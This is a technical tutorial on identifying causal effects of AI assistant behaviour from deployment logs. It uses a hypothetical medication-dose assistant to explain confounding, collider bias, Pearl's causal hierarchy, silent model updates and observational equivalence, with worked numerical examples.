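# Identifying causal models of AI system behaviour from deployment logs under selection effects

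## What a deployment log records and what a causal model claims

Companies that run AI assistants keep deployment logs, which are stored records of inputs, outputs and metadata (model names, times, error codes) from a system in real use. Engineers use these logs to see how the system behaves and to explain why it behaves that way, which is much harder. A causal explanation is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed something, but a log holds only what did happen. The log is also incomplete, because filters stop some answers, storage rules drop some conversations, and some users refuse storage. When entry into the data depends on the things an analyst wants to study, the data differ from the full set of conversations. Statisticians call that difference a selection effect, and collecting more data under the same rules does not remove it.

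Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about medicine doses. An analyst searches the log and finds that the assistant gives a dose less often to people who say they are clinicians than to everyone else. The analyst needs to know whether the statement causes the difference. If saying "I'm a nurse" makes the assistant withhold doses, the company should probably fix the model. If it doesn't, retraining the model to ignore the statement will cost money without removing the difference.

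The finding would be a bit odd, because controlled tests mostly show the opposite. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of language models' mental health advice, gave models the same short case descriptions in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional 95% of the time for caregivers and patients, but 66% for clinicians. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored how much necessary information models left out of their answers to medical questions, and all five models in the main comparison left out less when a doctor asked than when a patient did.

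Either this assistant is unusual or something other than the statement is affecting the logged answers. Nurses may ask about more dangerous drugs, a filter may delete the detailed answers that clinicians tend to get, or the log may be missing a large share of the conversations in which clinicians got what they wanted.

### One conversation, from user to log

The user state, U, is the user's job, knowledge, urgency and patience when they arrive. The service combines the user's message with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents a search tool retrieved. Together these form the context, X. If a user writes "I'm a nurse" and names a drug, both details are part of X.

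Next, the user may choose a model version, A, from a menu, or a router may choose it. A router is a program that sends each message to a cheaper or a stronger model. An input filter checks the message, and if it blocks the message, the user gets a stock refusal and the network never runs. Otherwise the network computes its internal state, H, which is the many numbers between its input and its output. It uses H to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler draws the tokens one at a time. The finished text is the raw output, M.

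An output filter can pass, cut or replace M, so the user may never see it. The filter's output is the delivered answer. The user's reaction to that answer, Y, might be a rating, a reworded question or silence. The last variable is selection, S, which equals 1 when the conversation enters the analyst's data and 0 when it doesn't. S depends on things like the user's privacy setting, a rule that keeps one conversation in a hundred, or a reviewer's decision to pull only complaints.

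```
U --> X --> input filter --> H --> M --> output filter --> delivered answer --> Y

Further arrows:
U --> A                             the user picks a model version
X --> A                             or a router picks one from the message
A --> H                             the version fixes the network's weights
X --> H                             the context is the network's input
input filter --> delivered answer   a blocked message gets a stock refusal
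M --> delivered answer              the raw output, if the filter passes it
U --> Y                             an impatient user rates everything lower
U, X, both filters, delivered answer, Y --> S
```

The core of this diagram is the graph in Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, which has U, X, A, M and Y. The filters, H and S are additions. The missing arrows are also assumptions. Leaving out an arrow from U directly to M assumes that the user affects the raw output only through the context and the choice of model. Jin and Syrgkanis think this is natural for a single exchange with a model that keeps no memory, but warn that it generally fails over repeated or multi-round interactions. In the dose assistant, it would fail if a memory feature fed the network notes from last month's conversations and the log left those notes out. Their graph also assumes that no arrow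 runs directly from A to Y, which is false if a model version is so slow that users rate it lower whatever it writes.

By default, a log records little of this. OpenTelemetry, an open project on software monitoring, has a draft standard for what a program should record about each call to a generative model, called *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It recommends recording the name of the model that responded, the token counts, the temperature (a setting for how random the sampling is) and the finish reason (why the text stopped). It leaves out the system instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers unless the operator opts in, because such text is bulky and often sensitive. A log on the default settings therefore contains A but not X or M. The analyst at the dose company can ask about the statement only because somebody switched on text recording beforehand.

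Records of filters vary by vendor. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, ran one reconstruction tool over worked examples in six vendors' trace formats. Some formats, including Amazon's for Bedrock agents and OpenAI's for its Agents SDK, have a place for guardrail events, where a filter's action would appear. The vendors' common gap was the reasoning behind a decision. This was a small pilot, with one example per vendor and one person classifying, so its results only suggest what real logs contain.

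Of the other variables, U is not in the log, though X contains some information about it. Operators rarely store H. The log records Y when the user does something visible. It may also contain M, the delivered answer, or both, and an analyst should find out which. Every row in the data has S = 1, because cases with S = 0 are missing from it.

One missing field in a log can make it impossible to tell which explanation is correct. In Gringras's tests, GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of 220 prompts in a doctor's voice, and for none of the 220 matching prompts in a patient's voice. A content filter may have removed the answers, or the model may have used up its 2,048-token limit before it produced any visible text, since 72 of the 73 blank responses had reached that limit. Gringras had not saved the finish reasons, and so could not tell which had happened.

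### What a causal model adds

The diagram above is a causal graph, in which each arrow points from a direct cause to its effect. In the dose assistant, the arrow from U to X means that a user's job affects what the user types. The graph doesn't show how strong that effect is or what form it takes.

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and independent noise, that specifies what would happen under interventions. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, write each equation as V = f(PA, noise), where PA is the set of V's direct causes, or "parents". For the raw output M, the equation is M = f(H, noise), where the noise is the randomness in sampling.

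An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines it as replacing one equation in the causal model. If an engineer inserts "I'm a nurse" into every incoming message, the presence of those words no longer depends on who the user is, while the rest of the system runs as before.

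The variable has to be cut off from its usual causes because of confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Working on a hospital ward could lead a user both to say "I'm a nurse" and to ask about a dangerous drug whose dose the assistant rarely gives to anyone. The statement and the missing dose would then be associated in the log even if neither affected the other. Confounding can also distort comparisons between models. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates it highly, so that the model's good score partly reflects who chose it. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends harder questions to the larger model, which can make that model look worse in a plain comparison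 of scores.

A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and analysing only some of its values can create an association between those causes. S is often a collider. Suppose the dose company's safety team saves every conversation in which the assistant gave a dose, its marketing team saves every conversation in which the user claims to be a clinician, and nobody saves anything else. Every user in that log who didn't claim to be a clinician got a dose, because their conversation wouldn't have been saved otherwise. Users who made the claim got a dose only some of the time. The log would therefore show the analyst's whole finding even if the claim had no effect on anything.

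Finally, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. If the log holds only delivered answers, we can't determine from it how many doses the network wrote and the output filter then deleted, no matter how many rows it has. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the only scores come from an automated judge biased toward long answers. More judged answers make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

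### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Wu and Wang label seeing, doing and imagining. The levels are easy to confuse, since people use the word "because" for all three in everyday language.

Seeing is about association, such as whether logged conversations with a clinician statement contain a dose less often than those without one. The analyst has already answered this by counting rows to compare P(dose | statement) with P(dose | no statement).

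Doing is about intervention, such as whether the share of answers with a dose would change if the company put the statement into every message or took it out of every message. This compares P(dose | do(statement)) with P(dose | do(no statement)). Because of confounding, these probabilities can differ slightly or greatly from the figures in the log, and the difference between them can even have the opposite sign.

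*ROUNDS* (2026), which tests how medical and general language models revise a diagnosis after misleading advice, provides a good example of an intervention. One of its comparisons changes only the description of the advice's source, from a layperson to a clinician, and keeps the preceding conversation, the wrong diagnosis and the wording of the advice the same. Final accuracy was lower with the clinician. Since nothing else differed, the change in description must have caused the drop. In Gringras's pairs, the doctor and patient versions also differ in wording, in the type of request and in at least one clinical detail, so the gap between them measures the combined effect of the credential and these other differences.

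Imagining, the third level, concerns counterfactuals about a single past event. For example, if a pharmacist mentioned her job to the assistant and got no dose, a counterfactual question is whether she would have got one had she left her job out. An average over all users doesn't settle this. If removing the statement raises the share of answers with a dose, it might help a few users and harm none, or help many and harm nearly as many. Wu and Wang class the rates of benefit and harm as third-level questions because they depend on how the two outcomes go together in the same person, and nobody ever observes both.

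A language model's answer depends partly on random sampling. Rerunning the pharmacist's message without the mention of her job produces an answer from new random draws, which is evidence about the effect of an intervention. The counterfactual is the answer she would have received on Tuesday if she hadn't mentioned her job, and finding it requires the same random draws as on Tuesday.

Ravfogel and colleagues make this precise. A network gives each candidate token a score. Adding a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picking the token with the highest total selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is then in the added numbers. Suppose the first token of the answer could be "500" (the start of a dose) with a score of 1.0, or "Please" (the start of a referral to a doctor) with a score of 1.4, and the random numbers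 on Tuesday were 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 1.3 and 2.0, so the pharmacist gets the referral. If removing the statement of her job raises the score of "500" to 2.0 and leaves the other unchanged, the same random numbers give totals of 2.3 and 2.0, and she gets the dose. If the second random number had been 1.2, "Please" would have won both times and the statement would have made no difference to her, though its effect on the average user is the same in either case.

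Logs don't normally contain those random numbers, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer which values could have produced the text that did appear. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct method, which reuses the values from the original run if they were saved. This method has a property called counterfactual stability: if an edit raises the relative odds of the token that came up the first time, that token comes up again. Both methods assume a particular way that the sampler turns noise into tokens, and their answers about Tuesday depend on that assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues defend theirs partly by precedent.

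### Three things a causal model could be about

"The assistant gives fewer doses to clinicians" could be a claim about any of three objects, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to support a claim about another.

The narrowest object is the model as a map from input to output, which describes how the raw output M changes when the context X varies and the version A is fixed. This map leaves out users and filters. For the dose company, the question becomes whether the network itself writes fewer doses when the message contains the statement, which can be answered without knowing anything about nurses.

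A causal model can also cover the whole service, from the arriving user to the delivered answer and the user's reaction, including the router and both filters. Operators usually care about this level, and it is close to how Frauen and colleagues frame development decisions, where a developer might change a prompt template, a routing rule or a retrieval policy, and the outcome might be task success, safety or delay. The service can show an effect that the network lacks. For example, an input filter that blocks any message containing both a job title and the name of an opioid would reduce the number of doses in the answers clinicians receive, without the network playing any part. An effect in the network can also disappear at the level of the service, as when the network writes fewer doses for clinicians but the output filter deletes every dose.

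The third object is the computation inside the network, the path from X through H to M. The question is which parts of H carry the statement and whether the output depends on them. The three levels apply here too, as *Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) shows for refusals. Finding that activity in some layer predicts whether the model will refuse is seeing. It supports the claim that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer produces refusals, since an earlier part of the network could drive both. Replacing the layer's activity and watching refusals change is doing. It supports a claim about effects under the conditions of the test, but doesn't establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. In the dose assistant, H might well encode that the user is a nurse, clearly enough for a simple classifier to detect, even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

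GPT-5.2's blank answers show how much the choice can change a result. Gringras scored omissions from 0 to 4 and counted a blank as a 4. When blanks were included, the doctor's versions scored worse than the patient's by 0.52 points. The study had planned in advance to exclude them, and doing so made the doctor's versions better by 0.41. A claim about the service has to count the blanks, because a doctor who gets a blank answer has received no help. For a claim about what the network writes, whether to count them depends on whether a filter removed the answer or the network ran out of tokens. The finish reasons would have recorded which of these happened, but they are missing.

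## Stating a causal question that logs could answer

Logs are most useful for answering a question about the network alone, namely what it would write if it received a given context. A complete log identifies the answer without any experiment. A log is complete if it holds every conversation, with all the text the network received and its raw output in each one. Filtered logs aren't complete and need separate treatment.

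### Why seeing can equal doing

Take one fixed model version that keeps no hidden state, so that nothing carries over from one request to the next except text in the context. The raw output M then depends only on the context X and the sampler's random draws, N:

```
M = g(X, N)
```

An engineer who sets the context to x is doing something different from an analyst who looks up the logged conversations in which the context happened to be x.

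1. When the engineer sets the context, the output is g(x, N), so P(M = m | do(X = x)) = P(g(x, N) = m).
2. In the analyst's rows the output is also g(x, N), but the analyst sees only rows where X = x, so P(M = m | X = x) = P(g(x, N) = m | X = x).
3. The sampler's draws are independent of the context. Knowing that X = x doesn't change the distribution of N, so P(g(x, N) = m | X = x) = P(g(x, N) = m).

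It follows that P(M = m | X = x) = P(M = m | do(X = x)) for every context x in the support, the set of contexts that occur in the data with positive probability. The analyst has no rows to look up for a context that never occurs.

This result holds whatever the user's job is, because the job can affect M only through X. A nurse and a plumber who send identical contexts get outputs from the same distribution. The same argument fails for a doctor comparing two drugs from hospital records, because a patient's health affects recovery in many ways other than through the prescription. The argument also applies to each turn of a long conversation, provided that X includes all the earlier turns as well as the latest message.

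### Inputs that the log leaves out

The derivation breaks down if the network receives something that the log doesn't hold. Call the missing part R, so that M = g(X, R, N), and suppose that X doesn't affect R. Then:

```
seeing:  P(M | X = x)      =  sum over r of  P(M | x, r) × P(r | X = x)
doing:   P(M | do(X = x))  =  sum over r of  P(M | x, r) × P(r)
```

The two can differ whenever R is associated with X, because the log then mixes the effect of the recorded text with the effect of whatever tends to accompany it.

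Memory features are one source of such missing inputs. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists between sessions. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a response may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the sources listed under it may not include everything that shaped it. In the dose assistant, if a nurse mentioned her job last month but not today, the log could show no credential even though the network received one from memory. The company can avoid this problem by logging the final assembled prompt, because X then includes the memory notes.

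Routing does less damage than it might seem to. If the router looks only at the context, P(M | X = x) still equals P(M | do(X = x)) for the router and networks taken together, even when the log omits the model version A. It just doesn't describe any single version. OpenAI had a router of roughly this kind in September 2025, when, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic. The equality can fail when the choice of model depends on something outside the context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that a user who reaches a usage limit may continue with another model, so how much somebody used the service earlier in the week can affect which network answers today. If clinicians are heavy users, they will get the fallback model more often. Recording A for every message solves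 this, since P(M | X = x, A = a) = P(M | do(X = x, A = a)) by the same three steps. (Comparing versions with each other is harder when users choose them.)

Operators also change the system prompt and the code that assembles the context. After users of its coding tool complained that answers had got worse, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three changes made in March and April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. It had also introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the context on every later turn. The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop when engineers tested the prompt line by line. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on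 a different schedule, and Anthropic's own tests didn't at first reproduce the problems users reported.

A log holding only the visible conversation and the model's name would have recorded none of this. The idle-session bug especially complicates causal claims. If nurses leave sessions open between patients more often than other people do, a bug like that would create a difference between nurses and everyone else that the word "nurse" did not cause.

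### Which model wrote the answer?

A provider can also change a network or its surroundings without telling the company that rents it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied nine model developers and seven hosts (companies that run other developers' models). All nine developers offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently pointed to. Over nineteen months, the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in turn. Even identical weights can behave differently on different hosts, because hosts choose their own numerical precision and may add content filters.

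A separate 2026 audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts to check whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users actually reach. None of the providers met the full criterion. Their documents didn't consistently supply a versioned name for the evaluated model, a version label visible through the API, and an explanation of which changes in behaviour would trigger a new evaluation. The audit also ran four small probes and found that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. Since no provider publicly tied the running system to one evaluated model, the audit couldn't attribute these variations to a particular mechanism.

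Both audits cover what outsiders can see. A developer can look up the version in its own records, so the gap matters most to companies that rent models, and for them even a dated name may not be enough. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026, using byte-for-byte identical prompts. Taken together, the nine measured effects of founder characteristics had changed (p = 0.005). For example, the bonus for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

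This is decent but inconclusive evidence of change. No single effect passed the strictest test, and the 2025 run didn't save the model name the provider returned. A repeat five weeks after the second run found no detectable difference from it, which makes ordinary run-to-run variation a less likely explanation. Facchini doesn't claim to know the cause, because the outputs alone can't show whether the provider changed how it served the model or replaced the model.

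A silent update can make the date a confounder. If the provider makes its network more cautious in May and a hospital signs up for the assistant in June, the later rows will contain more clinicians and fewer replies that give doses. Comparing conversations from the same week removes most of this confounding, as long as the log has dates.

### The effect of one feature

Even a log with no missing inputs doesn't directly answer the dose company's question. Contexts are long and rarely repeat, so for most values of x the log holds a single conversation, which can't show whether the assistant gives a dose 10% or 90% of the time in that context. The company also wants to know the effect of just one feature of the context, T, which equals 1 if the user's message states a clinical credential and 0 if it doesn't. To estimate this effect, the analyst has to pool many different contexts, and pooling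 brings back confounding because features of text occur together.

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives an example with ratings instead of doses. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays got higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a model to prefer higher-scored answers. That model wrote "Happy" in 21.2% of its outputs, compared with 13.7% for a model trained only to imitate the answers. Loghmani added the phrase after people had voted, so it had no effect on the scores, but the training process still rewarded it.

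The standard remedy is to compare like with like. Let W be a feature that affects the chance of a dose and is associated with T, such as whether the question concerns a dangerous dose. The adjustment formula is:

```
P(dose | do(T = t))  =  sum over w of  P(dose | T = t, W = w) × P(W = w)
```

In words, the analyst finds the dose rate within each topic, separately for messages with and without the statement, and then averages over topics using the same weights for both. A raw comparison uses P(W = w | T = t) as the weights instead, so each group keeps its own mix of topics. The formula is correct under four assumptions:

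- Within a topic, messages with and without the statement don't differ in anything else that affects the dose.
- The statement doesn't change the topic. The same goes for anything else in W, so the analyst shouldn't adjust for later events such as the assistant asking for the patient's weight, which may be part of how the statement works.
- Every topic occurs both with and without the statement. Statisticians call this overlap.
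- "Stating a credential" is one definite thing, so that different ways of doing it have the same effect.

The first of these is more plausible here than in most fields. Everything that affects M is in X, so in principle the analyst could satisfy it by adjusting for all the rest of the text. But overlap would fail, because almost no two conversations match in every other word. The analyst therefore has to summarise the text, and the summary can leave out something important. In the closely related problem of how a router chooses a model, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and logged context is enough.

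They also recommend double machine learning, which works better with long text. One model predicts the outcome from the text, another predicts the feature, and the analyst then relates the first model's errors to the second's. This improves the estimate, but it can't create overlap. If clinicians write so recognisably that the rest of the message always identifies them, the second model makes no errors and the analyst has nothing to learn from.

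### The dose example in full

Suppose the dose company has a complete log of 10,000 conversations with one model version. Users stated a clinical credential in 2,000 of them. Half of those 2,000 conversations were about dangerous doses, compared with a tenth of the other 8,000.

| Topic | Credential stated | Dose given | No credential | Dose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary doses | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 7,200 | 6,480 (90%) |
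| Dangerous doses | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 8,000 | 6,720 (84%) |

The bottom row is the analyst's original finding. People who stated a credential got a dose 70% of the time and everyone else 84%, a difference of −14 points. But the rates are equal for ordinary questions, and for dangerous ones the rate is 20 points higher with a credential. The raw difference is negative only because clinicians ask far more of the questions that the assistant is reluctant to answer.

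To adjust for topic, weight each rate by the share of that topic in the whole log, which is 82% ordinary and 18% dangerous:

```
with the statement:     0.82 × 90%  +  0.18 × 50%  =  82.8%
without the statement:  0.82 × 90%  +  0.18 × 30%  =  79.2%
difference:                                           +3.6 points
```

So the sign reverses, and the assistant no longer looks unusual next to Gringras's controlled tests, in which models left out less for doctors. If the conversations are treated as independent, the 95% interval from sampling error is roughly 1.8 to 5.4 points. On these figures, retraining the model to ignore credentials would make it give clinicians fewer doses.

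The 3.6-point effect is an average over everyone in the log. For the 2,000 users who stated a credential, the effect is +10 points. They got a dose 70% of the time and, with the same mix of questions, would have got one 60% of the time had they not stated it. A company deciding whether to strip credentials from messages needs this figure, because the change would affect only those users. For the other 8,000, who got a dose 84% of the time, stating a credential would have raised that to 86%, an effect of +2 points. This figure is the relevant one for a company considering whether to invite those users to state their jobs, assuming they could do so truthfully.

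These numbers depend on the topic label capturing every relevant difference between the messages. Suppose instead that, among dangerous questions, the assistant gives a dose in answer to 60% of those that include details such as the patient's weight and 20% of those that don't, whatever the user says about their job. If three quarters of the questions with a credential include such details, and one quarter of the rest do, the rates come out at exactly 50% and 30%, even though stating the credential has no effect. The details are in the messages, so the analyst can label them and run the adjustment again.

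### What counts as the same statement?

An alternative is to edit the text, adding a credential to some prompts and comparing the answers. This removes selection by users, who otherwise choose whether to mention a credential, but it doesn't guarantee that the credential is the only thing that changed. Research on edited prompts also helps show what "the effect of a credential" could mean in a log.

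The mental health audit *Curbside Chatbots* wrote its clinician versions as terse chart notes that named the diagnosis, its caregiver versions as plain prose, and its patient versions with misspellings and missing apostrophes, so that each would resemble how such a person might really type. That is a reasonable aim, but the gap between clinicians and patients then measures the combined effect of role, style and diagnosis. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which studies how models yield to false medical claims, comes closer to isolating the role by inserting one fixed phrase for each. But the layperson's phrase is "I read online that" and the physician's is "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", so they differ in confidence and in the source of the claim as well as in the speaker's job. "As a shop manager, I can tell you that" would be a better comparison with the physician's phrase.

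Models may also react to edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded a sentence without altering its meaning, the model changed its answer at a statistically indistinguishable rate of 14.1%. They then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when compared against rewording. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit is a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with the particular words used to make it.

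Gender may still have affected answers to the exam questions, because a rate of changed answers counts changes in both directions, and two edits with the same rate could push answers in different directions. Yang and colleagues also used a test that takes direction into account, and found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The dose company's 3.6 points is likewise a net difference, so random changes in both directions tend to cancel out, but the effects of anything that regularly accompanies a credential, such as medical abbreviations, do not.

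Facchini's investment experiment crossed founder gender, origin, university level and university country in every combination, giving 216 profiles with 25 calls for each. No feature was associated with any other, so there was nothing to adjust for. But the prompts had to convey origin through a name, and Facchini used only six French ones. The bonus for French founders vanished between 2025 and 2026. This change is clear if each call counts as separate evidence, but it was no longer significant once Facchini treated names as the unit and corrected for testing nine effects. With so few names, it's hard to separate an effect of seeming French from an effect of those six names.

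The same applies to "I'm a nurse", "ICU RN here" and "speaking as a pharmacist". A log contains many versions of the statement, and the adjusted figure averages over the versions users wrote. That average is meaningful, but it may not predict what happens if an engineer inserts one fixed sentence everywhere.

### Writing the question down

Joshi and colleagues use the word "estimand" for the quantity that would answer the question if somebody could compute it exactly. It's worth writing the estimand down before running any query, since the dose company's log has already produced −14, +3.6, +10 and +2 points, and all four are correct answers to different questions. A workable order is:

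1. Describe the intervention as something a person could carry out. "The effect of being a clinician" is too vague, because nobody can set a user's job. "The user's first message does or doesn't state a clinical credential, and everything else in it stays the same" is specific enough, if the analyst also lists which wordings count.
2. Define the outcome and where to measure it. For the network this is whether the raw output M contains a dose, with a rule for blank answers and for ranges like "one or two tablets".
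3. Name the population: which users, which dates and which model version.
4. List everything the network received, including the system prompt, memory notes, retrieved documents and settings such as reasoning effort. Mark what the log holds. For each missing item, ask whether it could be associated with the feature.
5. List the other features of the message that could affect the outcome and that tend to occur with the feature. Leave out anything that the feature itself could change.
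6. Count the conversations in each combination. If some topic has no messages with a credential, either narrow the population or accept that the answer for that topic rests on a guess.
7. Write the formula, and next to it the assumptions that the counts can't check.

The dose company might ask, "Among all 10,000 conversations with this model version, how much would the share of raw outputs containing a dose differ if every first message stated a clinical credential, in the mix of wordings that users now choose, compared with if none did?" To answer this, it would need the full context, the version, the date, the raw output, and labels for the credential, the topic and the clinical details. The estimate is +3.6 percentage points if topic is the only variable that needs adjusting for, which the company can test using the labels for clinical details.

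## Which models the same logs cannot tell apart

The effect of +3.6 points came from a complete log and a short list of assumptions. Even when the log is unfiltered, several causal models can fit every row yet predict different results if the company changed something. Such models are observationally equivalent, meaning they imply the same distribution of logged data, so more rows can't distinguish them.

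These models can differ in the direction of their causal arrows, in what happens inside the network, or in how the network responds to inputs that users never send. The remedy depends on which of these differences is the problem.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose the dose company's app includes a form for structured questions. For each conversation, the log records whether the user stated a clinical credential (T), used the form (F) and gave the patient's weight (W), but not the order in which these things happened. At least three graphs could connect them:

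- In a chain, T → F → W, the app offers the form to users who say they are clinicians, and the form asks for a weight.
- In a fork, T ← F → W, users open the form themselves, and it asks for both a job and a weight.
- In a collider, T → F ← W, the app offers the form to anybody who has mentioned a job or a weight.

In the chain and the fork, credentials and weights are associated in the log as a whole, but the association disappears among people who used the form and among people who didn't. In the collider, they are unrelated in the whole log but become associated within those groups. An analyst can therefore use the log to distinguish the collider from the other two graphs, but not to distinguish the chain from the fork. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences, as the chain and the fork do, are called Markov equivalent.

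The difference matters when someone wants to act. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 users stated a credential, and 80% of them used the form, compared with 10% of the others. Of the people who used the form, 60% gave a weight, compared with 10% of everyone else. So 50% of users who stated a credential gave a weight, compared with 15% of those who didn't and 22% of all users. Asking every user to state a credential would raise the overall share to 50% if the chain is correct, but leave it at 22% if the fork is correct.

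Standard methods for finding causal graphs in observational data identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence (*The Causal Description Gap*, 2026). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) works out which actions are still worth trying when a decision-maker knows the equivalence class but not the graph.

With only two variables, X → Y, Y → X and a common cause of both can all produce the same joint distribution, yet they imply different results for do(X = x) (Thomas, 2025, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*). A larger neural network wouldn't solve this, because any method that uses only the distribution would have to return different answers from the same input to be right in every case.

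Unlike most observational data, deployment logs usually record the order of events. If the credential came before the form, that order rules out the fork. It doesn't rule out hidden common causes, though, such as a job on a hospital ward that leads a user to mention both.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022), is a general result of this kind. It says that for almost all structural causal models, some other model agrees about everything anyone could observe but disagrees about an intervention. Observation would be enough if every model that matched the true one on all observations also matched it on all interventions. In the wording of *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the second level of the hierarchy then "collapses" to the first. The theorem also says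 that for almost all models, some other model agrees about every intervention but disagrees about a counterfactual.

"Almost all" here means that exceptions exist but have measure zero, just as a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a companion result with a different notion of smallness, in which the exceptions form a "meager" set. One consequence is that no statistical test could verify that a given system is an exception.

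The theorem guarantees that a rival model exists, but it doesn't establish how plausible the rival is or how far its predictions differ. The predictions can differ a lot. In a worked example from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet the drug lowers survival, from 40% if nobody took it to 25% if everyone did. Patients who took it survived more often because those with a natural resistance to the disease were more likely to get the drug. An analyst who saw only treatment and survival could fit the observed rates with a model in which the drug saves lives.

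The theorem is about inference without causal assumptions, so it is consistent with the earlier result that, for a complete log, P(M | X = x) equals P(M | do(X = x)). That result relied on assumptions about what can affect the raw output. The company knows these assumptions hold because it built the software, and it couldn't have learned this from the log.

The gap between experiments and counterfactuals can be just as wide. Ibeling and Icard use an example in which an experiment shows no average effect, although the variable it changes determines the outcome in every case.

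### The same answers from different internals

Two networks can assign the same probabilities to every answer in every context and still compute them differently. One might calculate how dangerous a question is, subtract a fixed amount if the user is a clinician, and compare the result with a fixed threshold. The other might sort users into clinicians and everyone else, then apply a separate danger threshold to each group. With suitable values for the thresholds and the amount subtracted, the two would behave identically.

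These networks are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every prompt, so neither logs nor edited prompts can distinguish them. This is harmless if an analyst only wants to know whether credentials change the answers, because the effect is the same in both networks. It becomes a problem when the analyst makes a claim about the mechanism, or when engineers need to predict what altering part of the network will do.

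Evidence about the mechanism has to come from inside the network, and more than one explanation may fit even that evidence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating whether two models share a mechanism without first working out what either mechanism is.

### Features that always occur together

The ambiguity most likely to mislead the dose company comes from what users happen to write. Suppose that all 2,000 users who stated a credential also used clinical vocabulary, such as "PO q8h" for "by mouth every eight hours", and that none of the other 8,000 did. As before, the assistant gave a dose for 90% of ordinary questions from both groups, but for only 50% of dangerous questions from the first group and 30% from the second.

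At least four rules would produce this log. The network might apply the 50% rate to messages with a credential, to messages with clinical vocabulary, only to messages with both, or to messages with either.

| What triggers the 50% rate | Dose rate, credential alone | Dose rate, vocabulary alone | Effect of removing credentials from the 2,000 | Effect of adding credentials for the 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
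| Credential | 50% | 30% | −10 points | +2 points |
| Vocabulary | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 30% | 30% | −10 points | 0 |
| Either one | 50% | 50% | 0 | +2 points |

The log contains no message with a credential alone or vocabulary alone, so it provides no data for the two middle columns. The effects of +10 and +2 points worked out earlier are both correct only if the network responds to the credential. If it responds to the vocabulary instead, removing the credentials from every message would change nothing.

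This is a failure of overlap, so the adjustment formula can't identify the effect. Software may still print an estimate, but it comes from the statistical model's assumed form rather than from the data.

The analyst can tell the credential rule from the vocabulary rule by adding "I'm a nurse" to a dangerous question in ordinary language and sending it to the same model version. The dose rate should be 50% under the credential rule and 30% under the vocabulary rule. Because sampling is random, the analyst has to send the prompt repeatedly, but a hundred runs give a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to detect a 20-point gap. Adding a second prompt, with clinical vocabulary and no credential, is enough to tell all four rules apart.

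### Querying only where the candidates disagree

With more features, the number of candidate models grows quickly and it's less obvious which prompts to try. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing the prompts and a guarantee about the interventions nobody runs.

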